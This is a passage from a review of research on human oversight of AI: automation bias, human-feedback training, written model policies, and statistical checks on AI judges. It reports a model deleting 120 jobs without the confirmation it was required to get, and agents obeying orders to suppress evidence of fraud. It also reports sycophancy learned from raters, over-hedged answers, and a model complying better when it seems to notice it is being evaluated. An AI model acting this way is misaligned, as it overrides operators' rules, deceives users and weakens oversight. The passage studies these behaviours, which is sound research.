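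Agudo and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy in a task closer to legal judgment. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three mock criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

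The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43% ended up with the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the group that had seen the AI first. Only 25 of the 150 people simply accepted the error, but many of the others moved to "medium", a compromise that was also wrong. On the two cases where the AI was right, people who had already seen its advice gave more accurate verdicts than those who judged first.

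In both experiments, people could replace their first answer with a worse one. An employer could instead keep the manager's first assessment on file and send every large disagreement with the tool to a second reviewer, who would have to work without knowing which assessment came from the AI. This would use the manager's independent opinion before the AI's advice could change it. Neither experiment tested this procedure.

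Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite another strategy, which reduces automation bias by withholding some of the AI's recommendations. The strategy's value depends on withholding the right ones.

### Feedback, practice and training

Participants in these experiments mostly had to guess whether the AI was good. Biermann and colleagues found that people could not verify the algorithm's quality even after using it. They compare algorithmic advice to a credence good, a product or service whose quality customers cannot judge even after buying it, such as a car repair. People made better decisions when the researchers revealed the correct answer after every round.

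Practice alone may help much less. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment by its author's team in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds with the algorithm. Similarly, most physicians in Schlicker's experiment did not report noticing the decline, although they had 40 recordings to learn from.

Feedback is hard to provide in the settings where oversight matters most. A hiring manager never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a bank learns which borrowers default but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The simulated anomalies on the EDPS checklist would partly solve this, because the employer would know the right answers and could show the manager what she had missed. It is not known whether the benefit that Biermann and colleagues found in an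 estimation task would carry over to planted cases of discrimination.

Training did poorly in the only trial covered here that bears directly on this problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. The training may have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse, but it did not make them safe overseers. In the résumé experiment, the apparent benefit of taking an implicit association test first was also uncertain.

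According to the radiologists' society RSNA, Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each AI output and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. His mammography experiment tested neither idea. An employer could make the manager justify a random sample of all her decisions, so that she isn't discouraged from overriding the AI.

### Power to change the output

The right to override is the only aid that nearly every oversight rule includes. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) isolated its effect in an experiment with 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich. They predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test, choosing advice from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to take the advice as their final answer, while the others could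 adjust it as much as they liked.

People chose the model more often when they could change its prediction (73% of the time) than when they could not (66%), and they were more confident in the predictions they submitted. But those predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points with adjustment and 17.4 without it.

The participants changed 63% of the predictions, so they were not just approving whatever they saw. But they were slightly less likely to change the predictions with the largest errors (60%) than those with smaller errors (64%), and when they did change a prediction, they moved it further if the error was small.

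We would expect this result if reviewers can change the outcome but can't tell when the model is wrong. Participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used, and received no feedback, so they had little basis for recognising a bad prediction. A reviewer with information that the model lacks could do better. For example, the hiring manager can hear that a recording is full of static, while the scoring module receives only the transcript.

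### When people and AI do better together

These results fit the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro's team, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone or AI alone. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, another 2026 meta-analysis, on people working with language models, found potential benefits that depended on the task, with substantial uncertainty.

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and tended not to when the AI was better. A person who knows more than the AI is presumably better at deciding when to use its advice. But greater skill helps only if people keep trusting their own judgment when the AI disagrees. The people classifying tissue samples were better than the AI, as were the physicians in the last three blocks of the heart-sound experiment, but both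 groups did worse with the AI than without it.

Results were better in two medical trials where the AI worked and gave doctors something specific to look at. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women in which AI-supported mammography found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a trial with 685 patients, software that pointed out possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

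These trials compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not, so they cannot show whether doctors with AI did better than the AI alone. In a trial of written diagnostic cases that Sánchez also reviews, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. An AI that helps on average can still mislead people badly when it fails, as the mammography experiments with wrong suggestions showed.

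In routine clinical work, outside the laboratory, a language model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics, according to a review cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin. Sixty-seven of these reached the final record, so the clinicians kept out about 42%. A bad recommendation in the record does not always harm the patient, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

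### From wrong diagnoses to unlawful decisions

Most of these experiments measured accuracy, but a reviewer may have less evidence of an unlawful decision than of a wrong diagnosis. A physician can hear a murmur in a heart recording, and another doctor can confirm it, whereas an applicant's file may not show that the AI marked them down for their accent. If physicians miss errors even when they can hear the evidence, a manager who has none will probably do no better.

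Some violations, such as a chatbot insulting a customer or a rejection letter lacking a legally required notice, are much easier to recognise than a heart murmur. The medical results may therefore understate how often overseers notice them, provided that the overseer reads the output and knows the rule.

The biased models in Jabbour's experiment come closest to linking the two kinds of error. A model that diagnoses pneumonia because a patient is over 80 is inaccurate, and it also treats people differently because of their age. The clinicians followed it even though they could see symptoms, test results and X-rays that contradicted it. But the researchers measured overall accuracy, not the gap between older and younger patients, so the 11-point loss in accuracy doesn't show an 11-point increase in discrimination.

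Participants in the mock trials by Agudo and colleagues made a legal judgment, but they were laypeople, and the researchers had chosen testimonies that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. Real legal and ethical cases are often open to reasonable disagreement, and a reviewer who is unsure of the standard has even less reason to overrule a confident AI. But trained judges have to give reasons and their decisions may be appealed, which could make them more careful.

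The frequency of errors differs too. The AIs in most of these experiments were wrong in at least one case out of ten. If a hiring tool breaks the law in one case out of 100, its reviewer will have far less practice at finding violations and will have to raise far fewer false alarms to be useful.

Detecting a violation and withdrawing the AI may not stop people from repeating its mistakes. In the tissue-sample experiments, participants who had received no warning still made the AI's characteristic mistake in 24% of the relevant cases after the researchers switched the AI off, four times the rate among people who had never used it. The bias in that task concerned coloured cells, and the participants had used the AI for only a few minutes. If people pick up biases about accents or ages in the same way, an employer that withdraws a discriminatory tool will also have to check the decisions its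 managers make without it.

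## Studies of human feedback in model training

In the tissue-sample experiments, people picked up an AI's mistakes and repeated them. Training on human feedback reverses the direction of influence, because the model learns people's judgments, including their blind spots. If those judgments are good, later reviewers have fewer violations to catch.

### How raters' choices shape a model

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The resulting "base model" can continue a document but often fails to answer a question. Developers next train it on example prompts with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. Human feedback training usually follows, in three steps:

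1. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts those choices.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If the reward model gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability:

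*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and equal scores give 50%. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and use a version of this formula to train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot whether it may reject applicants whose recordings sound bad. Answer A says yes and praises the employer's high standards. Answer B says that this could be unlawful discrimination if bad sound mostly affects one ethnic group. Early in training, the reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1.0, so it predicts that 31% of raters will choose A. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 1.17 if the rater chooses A and 0.37 if the rater chooses B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty. If 60 out of 100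 raters choose A, the average is lowest when A scores about 0.41 more than B, because that gap predicts 60%.

The third step can turn this mild preference into a strong one. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by a number called *β*, for moving too far from the starting model. If training finds the best possible balance, it multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((*a* − *b*)/*β*). A model that started out equally likely to give either answer would then give A 60% of the time if *β* were 1, as often as the raters preferred it, and 88% of the time if *β* were 0.2.

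### InstructGPT followed instructions better but was no less biased

OpenAI's InstructGPT was an influential early use of this method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine of the model's answers at a time. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

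When training the model, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The team explained that teaching the model to refuse requests raised difficult design questions, which it left for later work. It also called the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

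In the toxicity tests, human feedback mainly made InstructGPT better at doing what the user wanted. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

An earlier version of the same model, trained only on example answers and not on raters' rankings, was the least toxic of all the models, so adding the rankings did not reduce toxicity further. However, raters liked this version's text least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it may have written very short or broken passages.

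InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Both tests use pairs of sentences that can reveal a stereotype and measure whether the model assigns a higher probability to one sentence. When instructed to be respectful, the main version of InstructGPT scored as more biased. The researchers found no clear pattern and thought the model had become more certain of its outputs, whether or not they were stereotypical.

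Raters also looked for other harms, such as insults to a protected group, but these were too rare for the team to find significant differences between the models. At first the team also asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. A person comparing two answers lacks much of the context needed to judge whether either would be a legal or ethical violation.

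### Raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, even when they are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing records of human preferences, they also found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval can raise approval without making answers more correct.

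Researchers disagree about how much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and proposes that biased comparisons produce a biased reward model, and that training then amplifies the bias. The rise from 60% to 88% in the microphone example is a simple case of this. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because when a rater reduces a complicated judgment to a choice between two answers, agreement with the user remains as a sign of quality while much of the rest of the judgment is lost.

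In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. The table averages their published figures across the models, and higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% |
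| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Preference training had little effect on sycophancy on average. It raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. These decreases count against the strong claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*. The largest increases came from instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than human preferences do.

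This result does not rule out human raters as a cause. Developers of open models often use preferences supplied by another AI, so these models are an imperfect test of human judgment. The examples used for instruction tuning may also come from an older chatbot that learned from human raters, in which case the raters' preferences would enter at a stage where this comparison could not detect them. And models of this size may behave differently from the much larger ones that most people use.

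*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models and found that base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, while every version with further training did so. In Yang's tests, by contrast, base models gave up correct answers more often than the later versions. Base models are not built for conversation, so the difference may come from how researchers prompt them and filter their answers. Yao and colleagues also found that when a user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

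Developers can reduce sycophancy. Testing for it became standard after April 2025, when OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

Instructions to raters can also help, but they may produce too much of the behaviour they reward. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward answers that acknowledged the limits of the model's knowledge, and the model started hedging on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it responded that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to give hedged answers higher scores in general.

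### Raters disagree, and the model learns one answer

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The difficulty of the task probably explains some of their disagreement, because researchers on an earlier project agreed equally often when comparing summaries. OpenAI had also selected its raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers, so a more varied group might have disagreed more. However, an unscreened second group of contractors from the same suppliers agreed 77% of the time.

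Ouyang and colleagues warn that raters' identity, beliefs, culture and personal history may affect their value judgments, but they did not measure how much. Most of the raters were English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. To save money, the team had only one person rate most comparisons, so in those cases it could not know which answers other people would have objected to.

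Even if every rater had seen every comparison, the reward model could still have given each answer only one score. Suppose 36 of 40 raters enjoy a joke about foreign accents and four find it demeaning, so the odds in favour of the joke are nine to one. With *β* at 0.2, full optimisation multiplies the model's odds of telling the joke by about 59,000, and the four raters' objection would have almost no effect on the finished model.

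Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately. This would make the four objections count for more, but someone would have to decide which groups an output affects and how much extra weight to give their raters. Human feedback training cannot settle these questions, because the answers determine what the reward model learns.

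### Raters cannot judge what they do not know

OpenAI generally told its raters to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked, although some raters used a translation service to judge simple prompts in other languages. Skipping tasks avoids unreliable ratings but leaves the model with no human feedback on those subjects. The reward model still scores answers to such tasks, based on what it learned from easier tasks.

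Many legal questions fall into this category. The final evaluation instructions for InstructGPT listed "promoting illegal activity" as a harm, but a rater can apply that instruction only if she recognises that the activity is illegal. In the microphone example, a rater who knows no employment law sees one friendly, clear answer and one that makes things harder for the employer. Hiring more raters like her would show OpenAI more precisely which answer is popular without helping it identify the lawful one.

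Raters have even less information when a model acts as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task. *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, a 2026 paper that introduces a compliance test for teams of agents, points out that an agent's final response cannot show whether the agent checked that it had permission or limited its access to personal data. The paper argues that if developers reward agents only for finishing tasks, the agents learn to neglect the rules that nobody measures. Even an expert would miss these violations if they saw only the final response.

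### Writing the rules down and letting an AI apply them

Developers can instead write down what they want and have an AI compare the answers. Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of principles. An AI then chose between pairs of answers using similar principles, and Anthropic trained the reward model on these choices. The AI's choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness, but people still rated helpfulness. Anthropic wanted to make the rules more transparent, reduce evasive answers and avoid collecting new ratings whenever it changed its aims. It also wanted to learn how AI could help people supervise other AI.

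Human judgment remains part of this method, but people exercise it at different points.

| | Direct ratings | Written principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as harmful | Each rater, guided by instructions | The authors of the principles |
| Who compares the answers | Raters | An AI model |
| How people look for mistakes | By comparing raters with each other | By checking test cases and a sample of the AI's decisions |
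| What one person's mistake affects | One comparison | Every comparison to which the principle applies |

Written rules can resolve some disagreement among raters. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes documents containing instructions for an AI that classifies conversations, including one on harassment that is more than 300 lines long. The instructions are meant to settle borderline cases that the AI would otherwise decide using its own assumptions. In the accent example, the people writing the rules could prohibit the joke regardless of what the majority thought of it. But if they saw nothing wrong with the joke, the AI would consistently approve it.

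The rules can also conflict or leave gaps. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes that when several models interpret the same policy differently, the policy may be at fault. A low compliance score can therefore be a reason to rewrite a rule as well as to retrain the model.

Current developers combine both methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that later training aimed to match the model's behaviour to the values in a published constitution. Paid workers still chose between answers, evaluated safety and tried to provoke bad behaviour. To look for problems, Anthropic had AI tools summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims. People therefore saw only a tiny part of what the model had done, largely selected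 by AI.

### How often models follow their developers' policies

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a policy for its models. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations to test compliance with it. At least one researcher reviewed each conversation, and people checked the rubric that explained what compliance meant in that case. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the answers.

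GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe attribute the improvement partly to better alignment and partly to policy changes made after OpenAI trained the older models. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations were simple and the scores did not reflect how important each rule was. The highest-scoring model was also the grader and may have favoured its own way of answering.

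Outside researchers have found larger gaps, especially when users push back. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) turned policies and laws into test questions, some of which pressured the model to break a rule. GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's strict rules in 36% of tests, while two Claude models broke the strict rules in Anthropic's constitution in 0% and 3%. The Model Spec seems harder to follow, because the same Claude models broke its strict rules about 19% of the time. The Model Spec also appeared 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, broke the Model Spec's strict rules less often than GPT-4o but more often than the Claude models.

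These numbers depended heavily on the choice of AI judge. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35% with the main judge, 22.5% with a second and 42.5% with a third, but the models' overall ranking barely changed. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how consistently models followed their own developers' policies and also found differences between developers. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

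Anthropic tests its models in about 3,200 simulated sessions, in which one AI probes the model and another scores its behaviour. One score measures violations of Anthropic's constitution for its models. Anthropic considers such scores useful mainly for comparing models, since they depend on the scenarios it chose. Opus 5 did particularly well on this measure but sometimes found reasons not to follow explicit rules. In one session, the system required it to get the user's confirmation in the current turn before deleting any data. Opus 5 quoted this rule, decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough, and deleted 120 jobs.

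A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6, but its outputs stated much more often that it seemed to be in an evaluation. Sonnet 5 could therefore comply less in ordinary use than it did in the evaluation.

These tests do not show whether written principles work better than direct ratings, because they compare finished models that differ in data, size and many other respects. A fair comparison would train the same model twice, once with each method, and then have independent experts look for violations. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan asks developers to publish how they make models follow their policies and how well they succeed. Outsiders could then compare a developer's results with its written commitments, but publishing this information would not make the policies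 lawful.

### Following a policy is different from obeying the law

A developer can forbid lawful behaviour, such as writing insults, and can overlook behaviour that is illegal in one country but not another. Many legal duties also apply to organisations, and a model's answer cannot fulfil them. For example, a hiring tool could fully follow its developer's policy while the employer failed to appoint the competent overseer that the AI Act requires. Rhodes and Singer had AI judges examine 1,003 rules from 11 documents and decide whether an AI could obey or break each rule in a single response or action. The judges decided that it could for 68% of the rules in developers' policies, but only 32% of those in AI transparency laws and 25% of those in financial conduct rules.

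Models can do worse on legal rules than on company policies even when the legal rules apply to their answers. In Rhodes and Singer's tests, GPT-4o scored 0.708 out of 1 on developers' policies and 0.461 on AI transparency laws. The difference for the Claude models was too small to be sure of.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break EU law when a user makes a harmless request. Each task could be done legally or illegally and covered an area such as data protection, discrimination, copyright or consumer protection. The researchers checked the agent's actions against a rubric based on legislation, so they did not need an AI judge.

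Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the seven models, acted lawfully in 55.3% of usable runs, compared with 49.5% for GPT-4.1 and 38.1% for Qwen3 14B, the worst. Giving Gemini the relevant legal text and telling it to comply made almost no difference. Having the legal text was apparently not enough for the model to apply the law while doing another task.

These percentages do not estimate how often agents break the law in ordinary work, because the researchers designed every task to offer an illegal option. They also discarded runs in which the agent did not use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst-affected category. All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, and the test covered only single steps. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (July 2026) found that existing tests still did not systematically check whether agents obey the law in real use.

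Some violations require no legal expertise to recognise. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told company AI agents to suppress evidence of fraud and violence. The agents obeyed in most runs. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 always refused, while GLM 4.7 always obeyed and usually reasoned explicitly about protecting the firm. The models that obeyed had often recognised the crime, so teaching them more law would probably not have stopped them.

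## Studies of human checks on automated judges

In Rhodes and Singer's tests, a model's violation rate depended heavily on which AI judge graded its answers. Someone has to check the judges' grades to find out which judge is most accurate.

Replacing AI judges with people would cost too much. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that checking one AI system against a regulation can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. A developer that wants to test 10,000 chatbot answers after every update cannot pay experts to read them all. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety questions rarely have an answer key, so large-scale safety testing depends almost entirely on AI judges.

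### What people contribute

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) followed most of the steps of a human check when they studied how chatbots reply to users with symptoms of psychosis.

1. Writing the criteria. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped to develop seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion. The team tried the questions on three practice cases and rewrote those on which raters disagreed.
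2. Labelling a sample. Two people independently answered all seven questions for 64 replies, which made 448 judgments each.
3. Settling disputes. Where the two disagreed, they reviewed the case together and chose one answer.
4. Testing the judge. The team compared three AI judges with the agreed labels, question by question.

A developer can then revise the judge's instructions, replace the judge, or have people answer the questions it handles badly. In this study, the best judge matched the human labels perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The judges did much worse on the vaguer question of whether a reply "embellished" a delusion. The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so a judge that matched them perfectly could still have repeated their mistakes.

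### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to score a judge is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which it and a person give the same verdict. This works badly when violations are rare. If 4% of outputs are violations, a program that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human checker 96% of the time. A useful judge that catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other outputs agrees only 94.4% of the time.

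Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person each kept their overall flagging rate but flagged outputs at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that never flags anything scores 0. The useful judge flags 8% of outputs and the person flags 4%, so by chance they would agree on 88.6% of them (0.04 × 0.08 + 0.96 × 0.92). The judge's kappa is (0.944 − 0.886) / (1 − 0.886), or about 0.51.

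Kappa also depends on the base rate. If half of the outputs were violations, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.75, although its raw agreement would fall to 87.5%. Kappa can fall sharply when violations are very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, one judge had a kappa of 0.85 on violations involving file reading. On two rare types, its kappa was slightly below zero despite high raw agreement, because of a few disagreements about a handful of violations.

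Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend Youden's *J*, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (*h* − *f*), which does not change with the base rate. They compared two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which were violations. The kappas below follow from their published counts.

| Judge | Violations caught | Sound outputs flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa | *h* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
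| A | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 84.7% | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| B | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 89.5% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Never flags | 0 of 83 | 0 of 917 | 91.7% | 0 | 0 |

The useless judge has the highest raw agreement, B has the highest kappa, and A has the highest *h* − *f*. A is the better choice for comparing two chatbots because the measured gap between their violation rates is the true gap multiplied by *h* − *f*. A ten-point gap would appear as 6.1 points with A and 4.9 with B. But if the developer wanted the judge to block outputs automatically, it might prefer B, which misses 16 more violations than A but wrongly blocks 64 fewer outputs.

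A judge's ranking can also depend on the benchmark. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on another benchmark. The judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench had 85% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.51. The two figures differ partly because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

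Norman and colleagues also found that repeating a test does not replace checking it against human labels. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time, but it was biased towards one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

### How closely judges match people on safety, fairness and law

On safety, the best automated judges agree with people almost as well as two people agree with each other. In the psychosis study, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, compared with 0.80 between the two human raters. A majority vote of the three judges, at 0.74, did not improve on the best one. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, reports a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people.

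Results are worse in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of harmful replies from AI counsellors. The automated judge's raw agreement with two experts was 78% to 87%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge flagged more than 91% of the replies that the experts called harmful. Together with the low kappa, this implies that it also flagged a large share of the harmless ones.

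*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports the strongest fairness result, with a judge that agreed with human labels on 98.8% of 720 items about hiring, housing and other fields (kappa 0.98). But all the human labels came from one author, who knew the study's hypotheses. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, GPT-4o's kappa with human labels was 0.61 on gender and caste discrimination.

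AI judges have more trouble detecting bias in how a model reached its answer. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) asked AI judges whether a hate-speech detector's predictions relied on bias or stereotypes. The judges were less reliable than tools that trace which words influenced the prediction. An AI judge reading one applicant's score would have the same difficulty as the hiring manager, because the score alone does not show that an accent lowered it.

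Marino and colleagues tested AI judges on legal criteria. They had an AI write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Three legal experts rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the AI Act. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the median expert on all but seven extracts. Its kappa was 0.86, using a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The weakest, o3 mini, rated the system as more compliant than the median expert did in 54.2% of cases and as less compliant in only 1.7%. An employer that used o3 mini would approve documentation that lawyers doubt. Even Gemini assessed only what the documents described, which is closer to formal compliance than to outcome compliance.

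### Judges may not apply the criteria people write

A judge can also reach high agreement while ignoring its instructions. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges rewritten safety policies. Under one policy, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. On prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the original policy barely changed their accuracy, which suggests that they had been applying standards learned in training.

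The researchers then kept the rewritten rules but asked the judges to answer "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". The judges followed the rules more than twice as well, so they could mostly interpret them correctly. In a similar test on medical conversations, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria. The verdicts should have flipped, but did so in only 16.8% of cases with one model and 32.2% with another.

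This weakens the first human contribution, writing the criteria. Suppose an employer instructs a judge to flag any rejection that resulted from a bad microphone. If the judge was trained to treat poor sound as a fair reason to reject someone, it may still pass those rejections. The employer would find out only if its human-labelled sample included cases where the employer's rule differs from the usual one.

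### Working back to the true violation rate

A developer can still use an imperfect judge if it knows how often the judge errs. Flags come from violations that the judge catches and from sound outputs that it flags by mistake. With a true violation rate *p*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the expected flagged rate is *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

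Suppose a judge flags 8% of outputs, catching 80% of violations (*h*) and wrongly flagging 5% of sound outputs (*f*). The true violation rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 4%. Out of 10,000 outputs, 400 are violations. The judge catches 320 of them and wrongly flags 480 of the 9,600 sound outputs. A developer that took the flags at face value would report a violation rate of 8%, twice the true rate.

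Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The errors it addresses can be large. Collot's judge A flagged 19.6% of outputs when 8.3% were violations. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three judges checked the same privacy policies for contradictions and gave rates of 6.5%, 13.0% and 16.4%. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked 37.9% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions as incorrect, while human raters marked 28.0% as incorrect. The judge caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the right ones.

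People estimate *h* and *f* by labelling outputs that the judge has also graded. Suppose they label 100 outputs as violations and 100 as sound, and the judge flags 80 of the violations and 5 of the sound outputs. The estimates are then 80% for *h* and 5% for *f*. But another 100 sound outputs could easily have produced three or seven false alarms. The formula gives a true rate of 6.5% if *f* is 3%, and 1.4% if *f* is 7%.

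The variance of the corrected rate, which determines the width of the confidence interval, is approximately:

[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *h*(1 − *h*)/*m*₁] / (*h* − *f*)²

*F* is the flagged rate, *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of sound outputs and violations that people labelled. When *n* is 10,000, Lee and colleagues' small-sample version of the formula gives a 95% interval from 0% to 8.6%, so the estimate of 4% is compatible with no violations.

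About 98% of this uncertainty comes from *f*, because 96% of outputs are sound and any of them could produce a false alarm. Having the AI grade another million outputs would barely help. Labelling 1,000 sound outputs instead of 100 would narrow the interval to between 2.0% and 5.9%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how many outputs of each kind to label.

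A developer can save money by measuring *h* and *f* once and reusing them for every model, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can give wrong results. On biology questions, a judge's *h* − *f* was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. In the same case study, a correction that used shared error rates ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends checking and reporting *h* − *f* for each model, which means paying people to label a new sample when the model changes.

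### Prediction-powered inference

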